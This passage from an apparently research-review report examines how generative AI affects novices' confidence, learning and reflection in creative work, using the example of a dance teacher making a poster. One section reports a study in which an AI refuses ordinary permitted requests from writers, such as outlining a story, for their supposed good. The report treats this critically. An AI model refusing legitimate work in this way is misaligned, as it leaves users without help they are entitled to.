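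People rated the AI-assisted work about half a point lower for quality and 1.7 points lower for love, so they thought it was nearly as good but felt much less attached to it. In the British sample, the difference in love accounted statistically for about 55 per cent of the difference in authenticity. Carson and colleagues then tried to test whether love was the cause by asking the second American sample to dwell on either the passionate or the dull parts of the work they had made alone. Neither love nor authenticity changed significantly. The two ratings may reflect the same fondness for a piece of work.

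People also chose which works to recall, and they may use AI mostly for things they care less about. In the British sample, 59 people picked a craft or hobby project as their unaided work, and 25 picked one as their AI-assisted work. Someone who compares a hand-knitted blanket with an AI-assisted leaflet would report less love for the leaflet even if AI had no effect. Carson and colleagues relied on memories because they doubted that a task in an experiment would stir such feelings. That is reasonable, but it means they cannot rule out this explanation.

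People's ratings of how central AI had been explained less than 2 per cent of the differences in their feelings of authenticity. If credit simply followed the share of the work a person had done, those feelings should have fallen steadily as AI did more. Carson and colleagues conclude that any use of AI seems to reduce authenticity. Their participants may have reacted more to the idea of having used AI than to what it did, or may have misjudged its share of the work.

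Novices may lose less in this way than trained people. Carson and colleagues cite a study of people making music with AI (He, 2026) in which experts' sense of ownership and control fell more than novices' did, probably because the tool replaced skills the experts had built their identity on. Other people's judgements matter too. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) found that personalising an AI tool may increase the credit the user gets for an image, but does not make people find the image more beautiful. If the dance teacher trained a program on her own sketches, her colleagues might give her more credit for the poster, and she might give herself more too.

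### What better AI output should do to confidence

Comparing herself with the AI should raise the teacher's confidence if she thinks it is worse at posters than she is, and lower it if she thinks it is better. Better AI output should therefore lower confidence, first because the work is harder to match and later because AI's reputation improves. In another of Reich and Teeny's experiments, 800 people were told only that they were about to read a story by an AI or human author whose work had scored high or low for authenticity. Those expecting a high-scoring author were less confident that they could come up with a story themselves (3.46 versus 4.22), whether the author was AI or human.

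AI's reputation may change slowly, though. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that, in 16 experiments with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, readers enjoyed creative writing less when they believed AI was involved. Nothing the researchers tried, including making the AI seem more human, reliably reduced this bias. If it lasts, people will keep some of the confidence they gain from looking down on AI, but only when they know that AI made the work. Novices who mistake AI work for a person's will compare themselves with a talented human who doesn't exist, and this mistake becomes easier to make as the output improves.

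Credit works differently, because if Bandura is right about outside aids, better output should mostly raise the confidence of people who take credit for it. It may even lower the confidence of people who credit the program but had expected to manage without help. They also have less to add as the program improves, and the small difference in quality that Carson and colleagues found suggests that a better result would not feel more like their own. So better AI may well raise some users' confidence and lower others', with little change in the average.

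A dance teacher can give the program all the credit for a superb poster and feel no worse about their own ability. The poster is more likely to hurt the confidence of a colleague who has drawn the posters for her own class for years and was fairly pleased with them.

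## What people can do once the AI is taken away

Whether a dance teacher is proud of a poster she made with AI or disappointed with it, her feelings don't show what she could make alone. She would find out if the program stopped working when she needed a new poster.

Some writers already worry that AI tools could keep learners from building their own skills. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI storytelling tool built with writers, one participant said of certain writing skills that "you only get better by doing it". Another was glad the tool had not existed in childhood, because "I would have relied on it way too much". A few opposed deliberately making the tool less helpful to students and preferred to let students decide. Most of these opinions concern future learners more than the writers' own abilities, and to test them, researchers have to watch people work without AI.

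### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) review research on how generative AI affects human abilities. They call the erosion of skills "deskilling" and the failure to acquire a basic skill during training "never-skilling". Never-skilling is the main risk for the dance teacher.

Erosion and failure to learn can look identical in a study's headline result. In this example, which uses invented scores out of 100 on a drawing test without AI, one group uses AI for three months and a comparison group does not:

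| What happened | AI group, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill erosion | 60, then 48 | 60, then 60 | −12 |
| Failure to learn | 30, then 33 | 30, then 45 | −12 |
| Ordinary forgetting | 60, then 48 | 60, then 48 | 0 |

The difference-in-differences in the last column is −12 for both erosion and failure to learn, so distinguishing them requires the scores from before the three months. Without a comparison group, erosion would look the same as ordinary forgetting.

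Scores on a final test given minutes after the AI is taken away also reflect tiredness, annoyance at losing the tool, and tips that people will forget by the next day. Riva and colleagues note that performance during practice is a poor guide to learning too, because conditions that improve it can make people retain less.

Few studies have all of these features. The best-known evidence of erosion comes from medicine, where doctors began using a non-generative AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. According to Riva and colleagues, in examinations done without the system, these doctors found a type of precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its use became routine and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

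An experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students is better evidence of failure to learn. Those who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got practice grades 48 per cent higher than classmates without access. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, they scored 17 per cent lower than those classmates.

### Creative tasks minutes after using AI

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) had 460 people list unusual uses for objects such as a tyre and a table, spending two minutes on each. For the first three objects, GPT-4o gave one group seven ideas and another group seven strategies for finding ideas, while a third group worked alone. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a fourth object without help.

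The AI did not make people more original even while they had it. People who saw GPT-4o's ideas did no better than those who worked alone, although its ideas scored nearly half a point higher on a five-point scale than the ones they then submitted. Perhaps they preferred their own ideas or could not tell which were better. On the fourth object, people who had seen strategies were less original than people who had always worked alone, and their ideas were more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ clearly from either group.

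In a second experiment, 640 people solved word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (it is "book"). GPT-4o gave some people the answer and others related words as hints, while a third group worked alone. The answers helped while people had them. On two later puzzles without AI, people who had received answers did about as well as those who had worked alone, but people who had received hints scored 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had worked alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

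The paper's results support only a warning about strategies and hints, not the abstract's broader warning that AI help may hinder independent creativity. Ten minutes is too short for people to lose vocabulary, so the effect is not an erosion of ability. The strategies and hints took longer to read, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have been tired. People may also have kept applying the same few strategies to the new object, which would explain why their ideas were alike. In the advertisement experiment by Fu and colleagues, people new to generative AI listed more unusual uses after working with it, but the AI had helped with a different task and had given them no list-making strategies to carry over.

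People rated their own creativity lower by the end of each experiment, including those who never saw any AI. But in the puzzle experiment, the average drop was more than twice as large among people who received hints as among people who worked alone.

### Five days with ChatGPT, then none

Ten minutes is too short to form a habit, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students for a week. Each day, the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an object and unlimited time to propose new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. On days two to six, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days one and seven, and again on day 30, when the object was a sponge.

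The table gives the results for unusual uses. Novelty is the sum of the raters' scores for all of a student's ideas, except on day 30, when it appears to be an average per idea. Similarity is a computer's estimate of how alike the group's ideas were in meaning, where 1 is identical.

| Day | ChatGPT group using it? | Novelty, worked alone | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, worked alone | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
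|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 7.50 | 8.78 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Yes | 30.77 | 41.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 6 | Yes | 14.80 | 39.84 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 | No | 13.02 | 17.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | No | 2.40 | 2.56 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The objects changed between days, and some invite more ideas than others, so the two groups' results can only be compared on the same day. Students using ChatGPT were well ahead while they had it. On day seven, without it, their lead in novelty was too small to rule out chance. They had fallen to roughly the level of the other students, but not below it.

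The text of the paper reports no difference on day 30 either, but one of its tables puts the ChatGPT users' total novelty 3.69 points higher (p = 0.038). They seem to have listed more ideas, each about as novel as anyone else's. They were also slightly ahead on day one, before anyone had used ChatGPT, so this hardly proves that ChatGPT taught them anything, though it does count against the claim that it harmed them. Baskan points out in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* that the study went viral with a much stronger claim, that using ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming may do permanent damage, which these figures don't support.

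The loss of variety is more worrying. On the five days with ChatGPT, its users' ideas were more alike than the other group's by an average of 0.13. With nobody using ChatGPT, the gap was 0.03 on day seven and 0.06 on day 30, nearly half the original. But the day-30 result is based on only one object. Each idea also appears in many of the pairs that the computer compares, so the paper's very small p-value probably overstates the certainty of the result. For the product features, the two groups were almost equally varied by day seven.

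Later findings are mixed. Kumar and colleagues found that people's ideas remained similar to one another after they had seen AI strategies, but not after they had seen AI ideas. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI did not make student essays more alike, either while students had it or a week later. The essays answered narrow questions about technical topics, which leave less room for variety than thinking of uses for a sponge.

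### Giving up sooner

Whether novices improve also depends on how long they keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and some could use GPT-5, which had been given the correct solutions, in a side panel. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three questions. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on right answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

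| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using it | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but with GPT-5's help even people who could not do fractions passed, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

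In that second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Because people chose for themselves how to use the AI, these results can't show whether hints are harmless. The 37 who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the comparison group, who had also worked without it. The groups probably differed in ability or effort from the start, even though a short test of easy problems had shown no clear difference. In Kumar and colleagues' puzzle experiment, which assigned hints at random, the hints did more harm than the answers.

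The participants could do fractions before the experiment and did not forget how in 15 minutes. But they had missed some practice, and some had become less willing to keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect that speed, and working alone then feels harder than before. The researchers tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the effect may have worn off by the next day.

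Something similar could easily happen with creative work, which depends heavily on persistence. A novice's first layout is usually poor, and it gets better because she sees what is wrong and tries again. Someone who has just watched an AI make ten posters in a minute may well find it unbearable to spend an evening on a blank sheet. But an online participant has no personal stake in a fraction problem, while the dance teacher wants people to come to her class and may even enjoy drawing. A fraction problem also has one answer, so anyone who stops early has plainly not finished, whereas the teacher can stop whenever the poster seems good enough. None of the three experiments included a creative task, so it remains a reasonable guess that the effect extends to creative work.

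The closest evidence from visual work concerns professionals. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* that AI sped up illustrators' early progress but greatly reduced how much further effort improved their work. Many then gave up some final quality to save time. That may be sensible for a professional with other commissions waiting, but a beginner who does the same misses the stage of the work in which she would have learned the most.

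### When people learn more with AI

Access to AI improved learning in at least one experiment. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI, which was almost always ChatGPT with GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent.

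Some of this gain may come from cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the test rules, and the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations without the students who admitted it. Nobody broke the rules on an unannounced second test a week later. The AI group still scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations), though chance could produce a gap of that size (p = 0.068). Graders also gave somewhat higher marks to the essays the AI group then wrote without AI.

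How students used ChatGPT seems to matter. Those who had it do the work for them handed in by far the best essays in the first session, 1.50 standard deviations above the comparison group. A week later, writing alone, they had lost all of that advantage. Those who used it mainly for explanations kept a lead on the test. But only 9 per cent of AI users, probably six or seven people, were in the first group, and again nobody had assigned them to it.

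Contractor and Reyes also pooled the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning. The average gain from AI was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This would put the average learner with AI above about 58 per cent of those without. Individual experiments can fall far outside that interval. Riva and colleagues report on 52 software developers learning a new programming library. Those who had used AI averaged about 50 per cent on a later quiz and those who had not averaged 67 per cent, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations in favour of learning without AI. By contrast, 194 physics students learned more from an AI tutor designed for teaching than from a well-run class.

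The pooled average comes from experiments on subjects such as mathematics and programming, so it does not predict whether someone will learn to draw. It does rule out the simplest version of the worry, that any use of AI leaves people knowing less.

### Learning from a good example

A beginner might learn something just from seeing a good finished poster. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with cover letters. In one experiment, 2,238 adults improved a badly written letter and read a short lesson on five principles, such as "less is more" and "make reading easy". Some then practised on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote it using the principles, while others practised alone or not at all. Afterwards, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

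People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had spent less time and typed far less. The gap was just as large a day later. In another experiment, with 2,003 people, the researchers only showed some of them the AI's version of the letter, which they could not edit. These people improved as much as those who had practised with the tool, so the gain came mainly from seeing the example.

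This is a strong result, but the set-up favoured the AI. GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles that the lesson taught and the tool applied, so closely imitating the example earned higher marks. Human readers, choosing which of two applicants to interview, also favoured the AI group, but only by 54 per cent to 50. Practising alone was also a weak comparison, because people who had done so for a few minutes without feedback did no better a day later than those who had not practised. In a third experiment, the AI also beat personal feedback from professional editors by 0.20 standard deviations on GPT-4o's marks, but human readers saw no difference.

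The cover letter and fraction results seem to conflict, probably because some answers reveal more than others about how to produce them. The answer to a fraction problem is a number, and someone who copies it learns nothing about how to reach it. A rewritten letter, by contrast, shows every principle at work. Lira and colleagues likewise note that a final answer in mathematics or programming often hides the process behind it. A poster falls in between, because the teacher can see that the title is large and the background plain, but not which layouts a designer would have tried and rejected. A finished drawing reveals even less about how to hold the line steady.

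Cover letters are supposed to resemble one another, so copying a good one is most of the skill. In the avatar experiment, however, people who saw pictures stayed too close to the example. Good AI examples may therefore help a novice learn the poster design conventions she needs, but do little to improve her ability to come up with ideas.

People who learned more from the AI still rated their writing skill about the same as people who had practised alone. Contractor and Reyes's students likewise scored better with AI but rated their knowledge no higher. Their confidence did not rise with their skill, so a novice who judges by feeling alone may give up a useful way of learning.

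### Why experienced lawyers gained more

In Lira and colleagues' experiments, AI examples helped weak and strong writers equally. A longer experiment with patent lawyers, run by the economist David Autor and colleagues and summarised by Riva and colleagues, suggests that people need some expertise before they can learn from AI. For three months, some of the 133 lawyers, from 11 firms, had an AI assistant for drafting patents and the others did not. The assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. The lawyers then marked corrections on a draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better on this task than senior lawyers who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average gain.

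Once the AI was taken away, the juniors who had used it did about as well as those who had worked without it, so it seems neither to have taught them nor to have held them back. But someone who looked only at the assisted drafts would have concluded that juniors were improving fastest.

*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a careful plan to randomly assign lawyers to work with or without AI, train the AI group to use the tool, and keep the expert raters from knowing who had used it. The plan made the AI group twice the size of the other, partly to meet Google's goals for winning users, since the firms draft patents for Google and Google staff helped to run the trial. If the final trial kept that ratio, only about 44 lawyers worked without AI. Splitting them into juniors and seniors leaves small groups, so a modest gain or loss among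 the juniors would be hard to detect.

A senior lawyer who reads an AI draft can probably see why one phrase protects an invention better than another, and remember it, while a junior sees only that the draft looks professional. The dance teacher is in the junior's position with her poster. The people working on cover letters may have avoided this problem because they had just read a lesson on what to look for. No experiment has compared AI examples with and without such a lesson, so this is only one way to reconcile the two results. If it is right, the teacher would learn more from a generated poster if she first spent ten minutes learning about contrast and visual hierarchy.

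### Creative skills after months of use

For users of creative software, the most important question is what they can draw, lay out, edit or compose by themselves after weeks or months with AI. Riva and colleagues' table of the main studies covers customer service, law, mathematics, programming, physics, medicine and short stories, but includes no trial that tested these skills without AI after weeks of use. Kumar and colleagues used only verbal tasks, and suggest drawing tests as a next step. The learning results from *VizCrit* and *MusicScaffold* come from tools designed to teach, so they are weak evidence about ordinary generators.

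The long studies that exist come from other kinds of work. In one study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant that suggested replies based on those of the best agents raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent. During outages of the assistant, the agents kept part of that gain. This is similar to the dance teacher's program failing on the day she needs a poster. But customer support has many recurring problems with known solutions, and an agent who has seen the right reply often enough can type it from memory.

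Chess is a better comparison in one respect, because players improve slowly and through effort. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study in chess clubs. Students who received AI help only at moments the system chose improved by 64 per cent, while those who could ask for it at any time improved by 30 per cent. The second group also practised less, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Both groups had AI and both improved, so the study found slower learning, not a loss of skill, and it cannot show how either group would have done without AI. The drop in practice is more troubling for a beginner who wants to learn to draw, because a student can make up for slow progress only by continuing to practise.

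## Prompting users to reflect

With an ordinary design program, the dance teacher can go from a vague request to a printable poster without forming an opinion about it. Some researchers who worry about overreliance want the software to interrupt her. The usual interruption is a reflection prompt, which is a question or small task that makes users state what they want, why they chose something or what else they could have done. If it works, she notices something she would otherwise have accepted and comes away with a reason she can use on the next poster.

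Koch, Liao and Casiez (2026), in *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation*, argue that designers build up reasons for their choices by accepting, rejecting and reworking ideas. When a program makes this effortless, designers can end up with many candidates and little idea why one is better than another. This may be what happened to the students in the ChatGPT course who had trouble explaining their own concepts. Koch and colleagues want AI to add "friction", a structured pause in which the designer explains, monitors or commits to something. Their article is a position paper, and they have not tested the pauses they suggest.

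### Where the question can go

A program can ask users questions before it generates anything. Koch and colleagues suggest holding back the image until the designer commits to a direction. The dance teacher could easily say who comes to her class, but she may have no idea what the poster should look like, so she would only be guessing if asked about its style.

A program can also prompt reflection after it shows a suggestion but before the user accepts or discards it. It might ask why she is rejecting a layout, or show a contrasting one so that she has to defend her choice. She can still change the design at this stage, so the question can prevent overreliance. However, she has already seen a finished picture, which may have replaced whatever she had in mind.

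After the poster is done, a program can show her the earlier versions and ask what she would do differently. This is too late to change the thirty copies but may help with the next batch. The philosopher Donald Schön called this kind of looking back "reflection-on-action" and called thinking while working "reflection-in-action". According to Koch and colleagues, most existing reflection tools support the first kind, although AI is well placed to support the second.

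### From describing to questioning assumptions

Researchers often sort reflection by depth, using five levels proposed by Fleck and Fitzpatrick. The examples here are invented:

| Level | What the person does | What the dance teacher might say |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Recounts what happened | "I picked the red one." |
| Explanatory | Gives a reason | "Red stands out on the noticeboard." |
| Dialogic | Considers other views and connections | "A nervous beginner might think it's for competitors." |
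| Transformative | Questions their own assumptions | "I assumed a dance poster had to show good dancing." |
| Critical | Considers social and ethical context | "Why do these posters always show slim young couples?" |

A deeper level is not always more useful. If the poster lacks an address, she only needs to describe what is on it.

### How Reflexa works

In *Reflexa*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool around the three middle levels. It is for creative coding, which means writing programs that draw pictures or animations. The user describes an idea, and GPT-4o writes the code.

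In the question dialogue, the user chooses a mode for explaining, exploring or transforming the work. The explaining mode looks for mismatches between the feeling the artist wants and the current result. The exploring mode suggests connections between visual elements, emotions and ideas, and the transforming mode proposes two or three bold changes of direction. If the user stays in one mode for two rounds, the tool offers a more specific follow-up, such as clarifying the goal.

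Every reply also contains working code alongside the "why" question, so someone in a hurry can copy the code and ignore the question. In the explaining mode, GPT-4o also has instructions to write a short summary of the justification, the part that Koch and colleagues want the designer to work out.

The version map shows each saved sketch as a point on a branching diagram, with its preview, code and conversation. Users can return to any version, copy it, modify it or merge it with another, which makes it easy to compare attempts. But when a user merges two versions, GPT-4o is instructed to write a rationale "praising the combination", and automatic praise is a poor way to encourage users to question their choices.

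Finally, the tool can generate variations. When the user picks a version to modify, buttons appear that each apply a ready-made effect, such as 3D or fractal animation. GPT-4o is instructed to add one "why" question to the new code, but the user can ignore this question too.

### Testing Reflexa with 18 artists

Wang and colleagues had 18 artists use Reflexa for 30 minutes and a plain chat version for another 30, in varying order. Both used GPT-4o and the same code editor, but the plain version had no reflective modes, map or variation buttons. Participants made four sketches with each system and rated their experience, and three experts rated the sketches. These are some of the averages:

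| Measure | Reflexa | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection on the process (out of 10) | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Reflection on oneself (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Reflection through experimenting (out of 10) | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Requests per person | 14.0 | 10.4 |
| Originality, rated by the artist (out of 7) | 4.47 | 4.03 |
| Originality, rated by experts (out of 7) | 3.67 | 3.27 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and the extra questions did not make the work feel more mentally taxing. One artist said the process "made me rethink what I was actually trying to express". The experts also rated the Reflexa sketches higher for novelty, aesthetics and completeness, though the artists' own ratings on those measures did not differ significantly.

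The participants were not novices in this report's sense. All worked in art or design, and Wang and colleagues required experience with p5.js or Processing, two common tools for creative coding. Five rated that experience as "little", so they were close to beginners at coding but not at judging a picture, which is what the dance teacher has trouble with.

The test also cannot show that the questions caused the gains, because Reflexa added the map and the variations at the same time. One statement used to measure reflection was "I made comparisons within the system to consider alternative ways of doing things". People are likely to agree with this after using a map built for comparison. Participants filled in the questionnaires after using both systems, when they could probably guess which one the researchers had designed.

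Wang and colleagues propose that Reflexa made people reflect, that reflecting gave them more control over the AI and a better way of relying on it, and that this improved their work. This is a mediation claim, meaning that one thing affects another through a step in between. The analysis they describe uses correlations between ratings, along with interviews. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.78. The order of events is also uncertain, because an artist who was pleased with a sketch might remember the session as more thoughtful and better controlled. To test the middle step, researchers would have to vary how much people reflect while keeping everything else the same.

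The reliance result is hard to interpret. Participants agreed more strongly with the statement "In the art process, I rely on AI" after using Reflexa. Wang and colleagues treat this as self-directed reliance, but someone who uses AI selectively and someone who accepts whatever it produces could both agree with the statement. Participants also rated their confidence in their results, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about confidence. The study did not test what they could make without AI afterwards.

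### Steps that users cannot skip

Reflexa's users could ignore its questions, but cognitive forcing requires users to do something before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted it to AI advice. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its advice at once, with an explanation. Others had to click for it, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice before seeing it.

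When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with a forcing step. The steps reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People with a forcing step found the right ingredient in 27 per cent of these cases, while people with no AI found it in 49 per cent. Across all the meals, the forcing steps made no difference to how well people did.

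People generally resisted wrong advice best in the versions they liked and trusted least. They rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex, trusted them slightly less, and were slightly less willing to use them again. The differences in trust and willingness were significant only among the half of participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking, and that half also benefited most from the forcing steps.

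Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on longer pieces of writing. In summer 2025, they asked 214 people online to review five AI-written pieces each, including a persuasive essay and a set of meeting minutes. Each piece came with the plan GPT-4o had followed, and three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. People rated how ready the work was, completed the forcing step, rated the work's readiness again and wrote feedback.

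The assumptions prompt asked people to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed, by choosing from a list or typing an answer. The what-if prompt asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People accepted faulty work least often after the assumptions prompt and most often after the what-if prompt. The difference between these two groups was small, and it was the only significant difference in overreliance. The assumptions group did not differ reliably from people who had clicked "Proceed", so the main analysis does not show that the prompt helps.

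The paper's appendix ranks the groups in exactly the reverse order from the main text. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it reports that the assumptions group judged the work correctly only 33 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent with both prompts, 52 per cent with none and 58 per cent with the what-if prompt. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted mistakes as correct answers, because it also shows people doing better on the faulty pieces, while the main text shows them doing worse. If so, the assumptions prompt may have reduced mistakes substantially compared with no prompt. But the appendix gives two tests of that difference, and only one is significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33).

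The effect on trust is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that people had reconsidered their trust in the work. The assumptions group changed its ratings more often than the group without a prompt, but the difference was not significant after the adjustment. A changed rating can also be worse than the original.

Ghosh and colleagues think the assumptions prompt did better than the what-if prompt because a plan already contains assumptions for people to find, while imagining a different outcome takes more work. GPT-4o's list of possible assumptions for each step may also have helped, since it gave this group extra information about the plan, whereas the what-if questions came from a fixed template. People rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. These results come from reviewing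 business-like writing, so they are only indirect evidence about posters.

### A good and a poor question for the poster

Suppose the program shows the dance teacher the couple in mid-lift and, before she can download the poster, displays this question:

"Take a moment to reflect. Are you happy with this design?"

She is happy with it, so she clicks "yes". The question asks for a judgement about design, which is what she lacks, and gives her nothing to compare the poster with. After a few posters she would probably click without reading. A better question would be:

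"You didn't say who the class is for, and this picture shows competition dancers. What would someone who has never danced expect from your class?"

The question points out a choice the software made for her, then asks about beginners, whom she knows far better than the software does. If she answers "that they'd have to be good already", she knows what to change, even without design vocabulary. The question starts at the level of description and leads her to consider another person's view, and perhaps her own assumption about what a dance poster should show.

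In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) suggest that AI could prompt users to reflect on their sketches. If a user draws rough triangles, the AI might point out the sharp forms and ask about them instead of turning the sketch into a polished image.

The better question also requires the software to detect that it filled a gap in the request. It could compare the request with the finished picture and list what it added, but it would still have to choose which addition to ask about, and a question about the typeface would not help her. The better question also steers her towards a particular fault, as a tutor's would, so her answer would not show that she could have found the fault alone. Coaching tools such as MusicScaffold, which prompts adolescents to reflect on the music they make, aim to build that ability.

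### Should AI sometimes refuse?

Users can answer any question carelessly. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026) therefore explores a stronger measure, in which an AI turns down ordinary requests from creative writers, such as outlining a story. The AI might say that the writer would miss out on personal exploration, or that an AI has no lived experience to draw on, and it suggests activities such as visiting a café to collect details for a setting.

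In mid-2025, Qin and colleagues tried this with 22 creative writers, whose experience ranged from six months to 23 years. Each brought three requests from work in progress, one for planning, one for writing and one for reviewing. They first saw GPT-4o answer normally, then refuse the same requests in several styles, including humorous, romantic and harshly critical ones. In one version it asked about the writer's motivation before refusing.

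Writers were more willing to accept a refusal when it matched what they already believed about writing. Many thought AI could reasonably refuse to invent ideas, but not to check grammar or look up facts. Writers disagreed about timing. One feared that a refusal at the start, when ideas are unclear, would make people give up more easily, while another said that being refused when they already knew what to write would spoil their enjoyment. Some refusals prompted a change of plan. One writer, who had been ready to edit whatever the AI supplied, decided to look for different experiences first to make the story more realistic.

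These are reactions to sample refusals, and the writers knew in advance that the AI would refuse. Qin and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed the suggestions, wrote better or relied less on AI. One reason given for refusing, that the AI lacked the ability, was also awkward because the writers had just watched it do the same thing. A writer who notices this may trust later refusals less, including ones that matter. A refusal also works only if the user does not switch to another program. The dance teacher could paste her request into one within seconds, and if she did not, she might end up with no poster.

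### Which effort is worth asking for

Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* that some of the effort AI removes is how people learn to judge their work. They describe a designer who sketches a layout, sees that it doesn't quite work, and learns something about the problem from the failure. After enough attempts, she can see which lines work. An image generator supplies a finished layout, so she skips the small decisions that would have taught her this.

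A character called the Enthusiast argues the opposing view in the paper's margins, in a debate with a Skeptic. The Enthusiast argues that people who never felt confident in their artistic skills can now finish something. The Enthusiast adds that older tools also had limits that shaped their users' judgement, so the way people learned before isn't inherently better. When a generator's result is slightly wrong, the argument continues, users have to work out what they want, and serious users reject, revise and try again many times. On this view, a good tool can speed up the work and still leave the decisions that matter to the person.

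The Skeptic replies that struggling with a generator may teach people more about managing the system than about understanding the work. Describing a picture in words also takes a different kind of thinking from drawing it, and a user who revises a generated image is responding to something that already has its own logic.

The Enthusiast's case is particularly strong for the dance teacher. Without AI, she would probably have had no poster or asked someone else to make one, and learned nothing about design either way. The cover-letter experiments also count against the idea that effort is valuable in itself, because people who practised with AI learned more despite typing less. The Skeptic's case is stronger for someone who wants to become a designer and would otherwise have practised.

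Effort seems most likely to build judgement when people learn something from it about the work that they can use again. Comparing a large title with a small one does this, as does deciding whether the lift suits beginners. Rewording "pink pastel" because it came out neon mostly teaches the quirks of one program, and hunting for the download button teaches nothing useful. Lining up text by hand wastes the time of a teacher who needs thirty copies by Tuesday, but it may train the eye of a student who will do it for years.

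It is harder to justify effort that users did not ask for. One argument is that people are poor judges of what helps them. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, although they learned more from active teaching. This shows that an unwelcome step may be good for someone, but it doesn't entitle a software company to impose one. The dance teacher only wanted a poster and, unlike a student enrolled on a course, had not agreed to any difficulty.

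Prompting is easier to justify when the question serves a purpose the dance teacher already has. Asking her what beginners would make of the lift takes a few seconds and helps her fill her class. Making her redraw the layout to improve her design skills serves a purpose she never chose, so the program should offer it as an option. Even helpful questions become a nuisance when there are too many. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing steps for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. For the dance teacher, that might mean one question before she prints thirty copies and none when she changes the typeface.

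## Letting users draft first, edit by hand and turn suggestions off

If a question makes the dance teacher realise that the lift will put beginners off, she still needs a way to act on that without handing the whole poster back to the program. Manual control gives her four ways to do this. She can make her own draft before the AI adds anything. She can limit the AI to one part of the poster, such as the picture or its colours. She can change the result by hand, for example by retyping "Unleash your passion". Or she can switch the AI off.

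### Drafting before the AI does

A draft gives a beginner something to compare with the AI's version. If she has already sketched a dozen people of various ages in a circle, she will notice when the program turns them into a couple in competition dress. A draft should also help her confidence. Bandura's theory ties confidence to what people credit for their success, and she can fairly credit herself for an idea she had before the program did anything.

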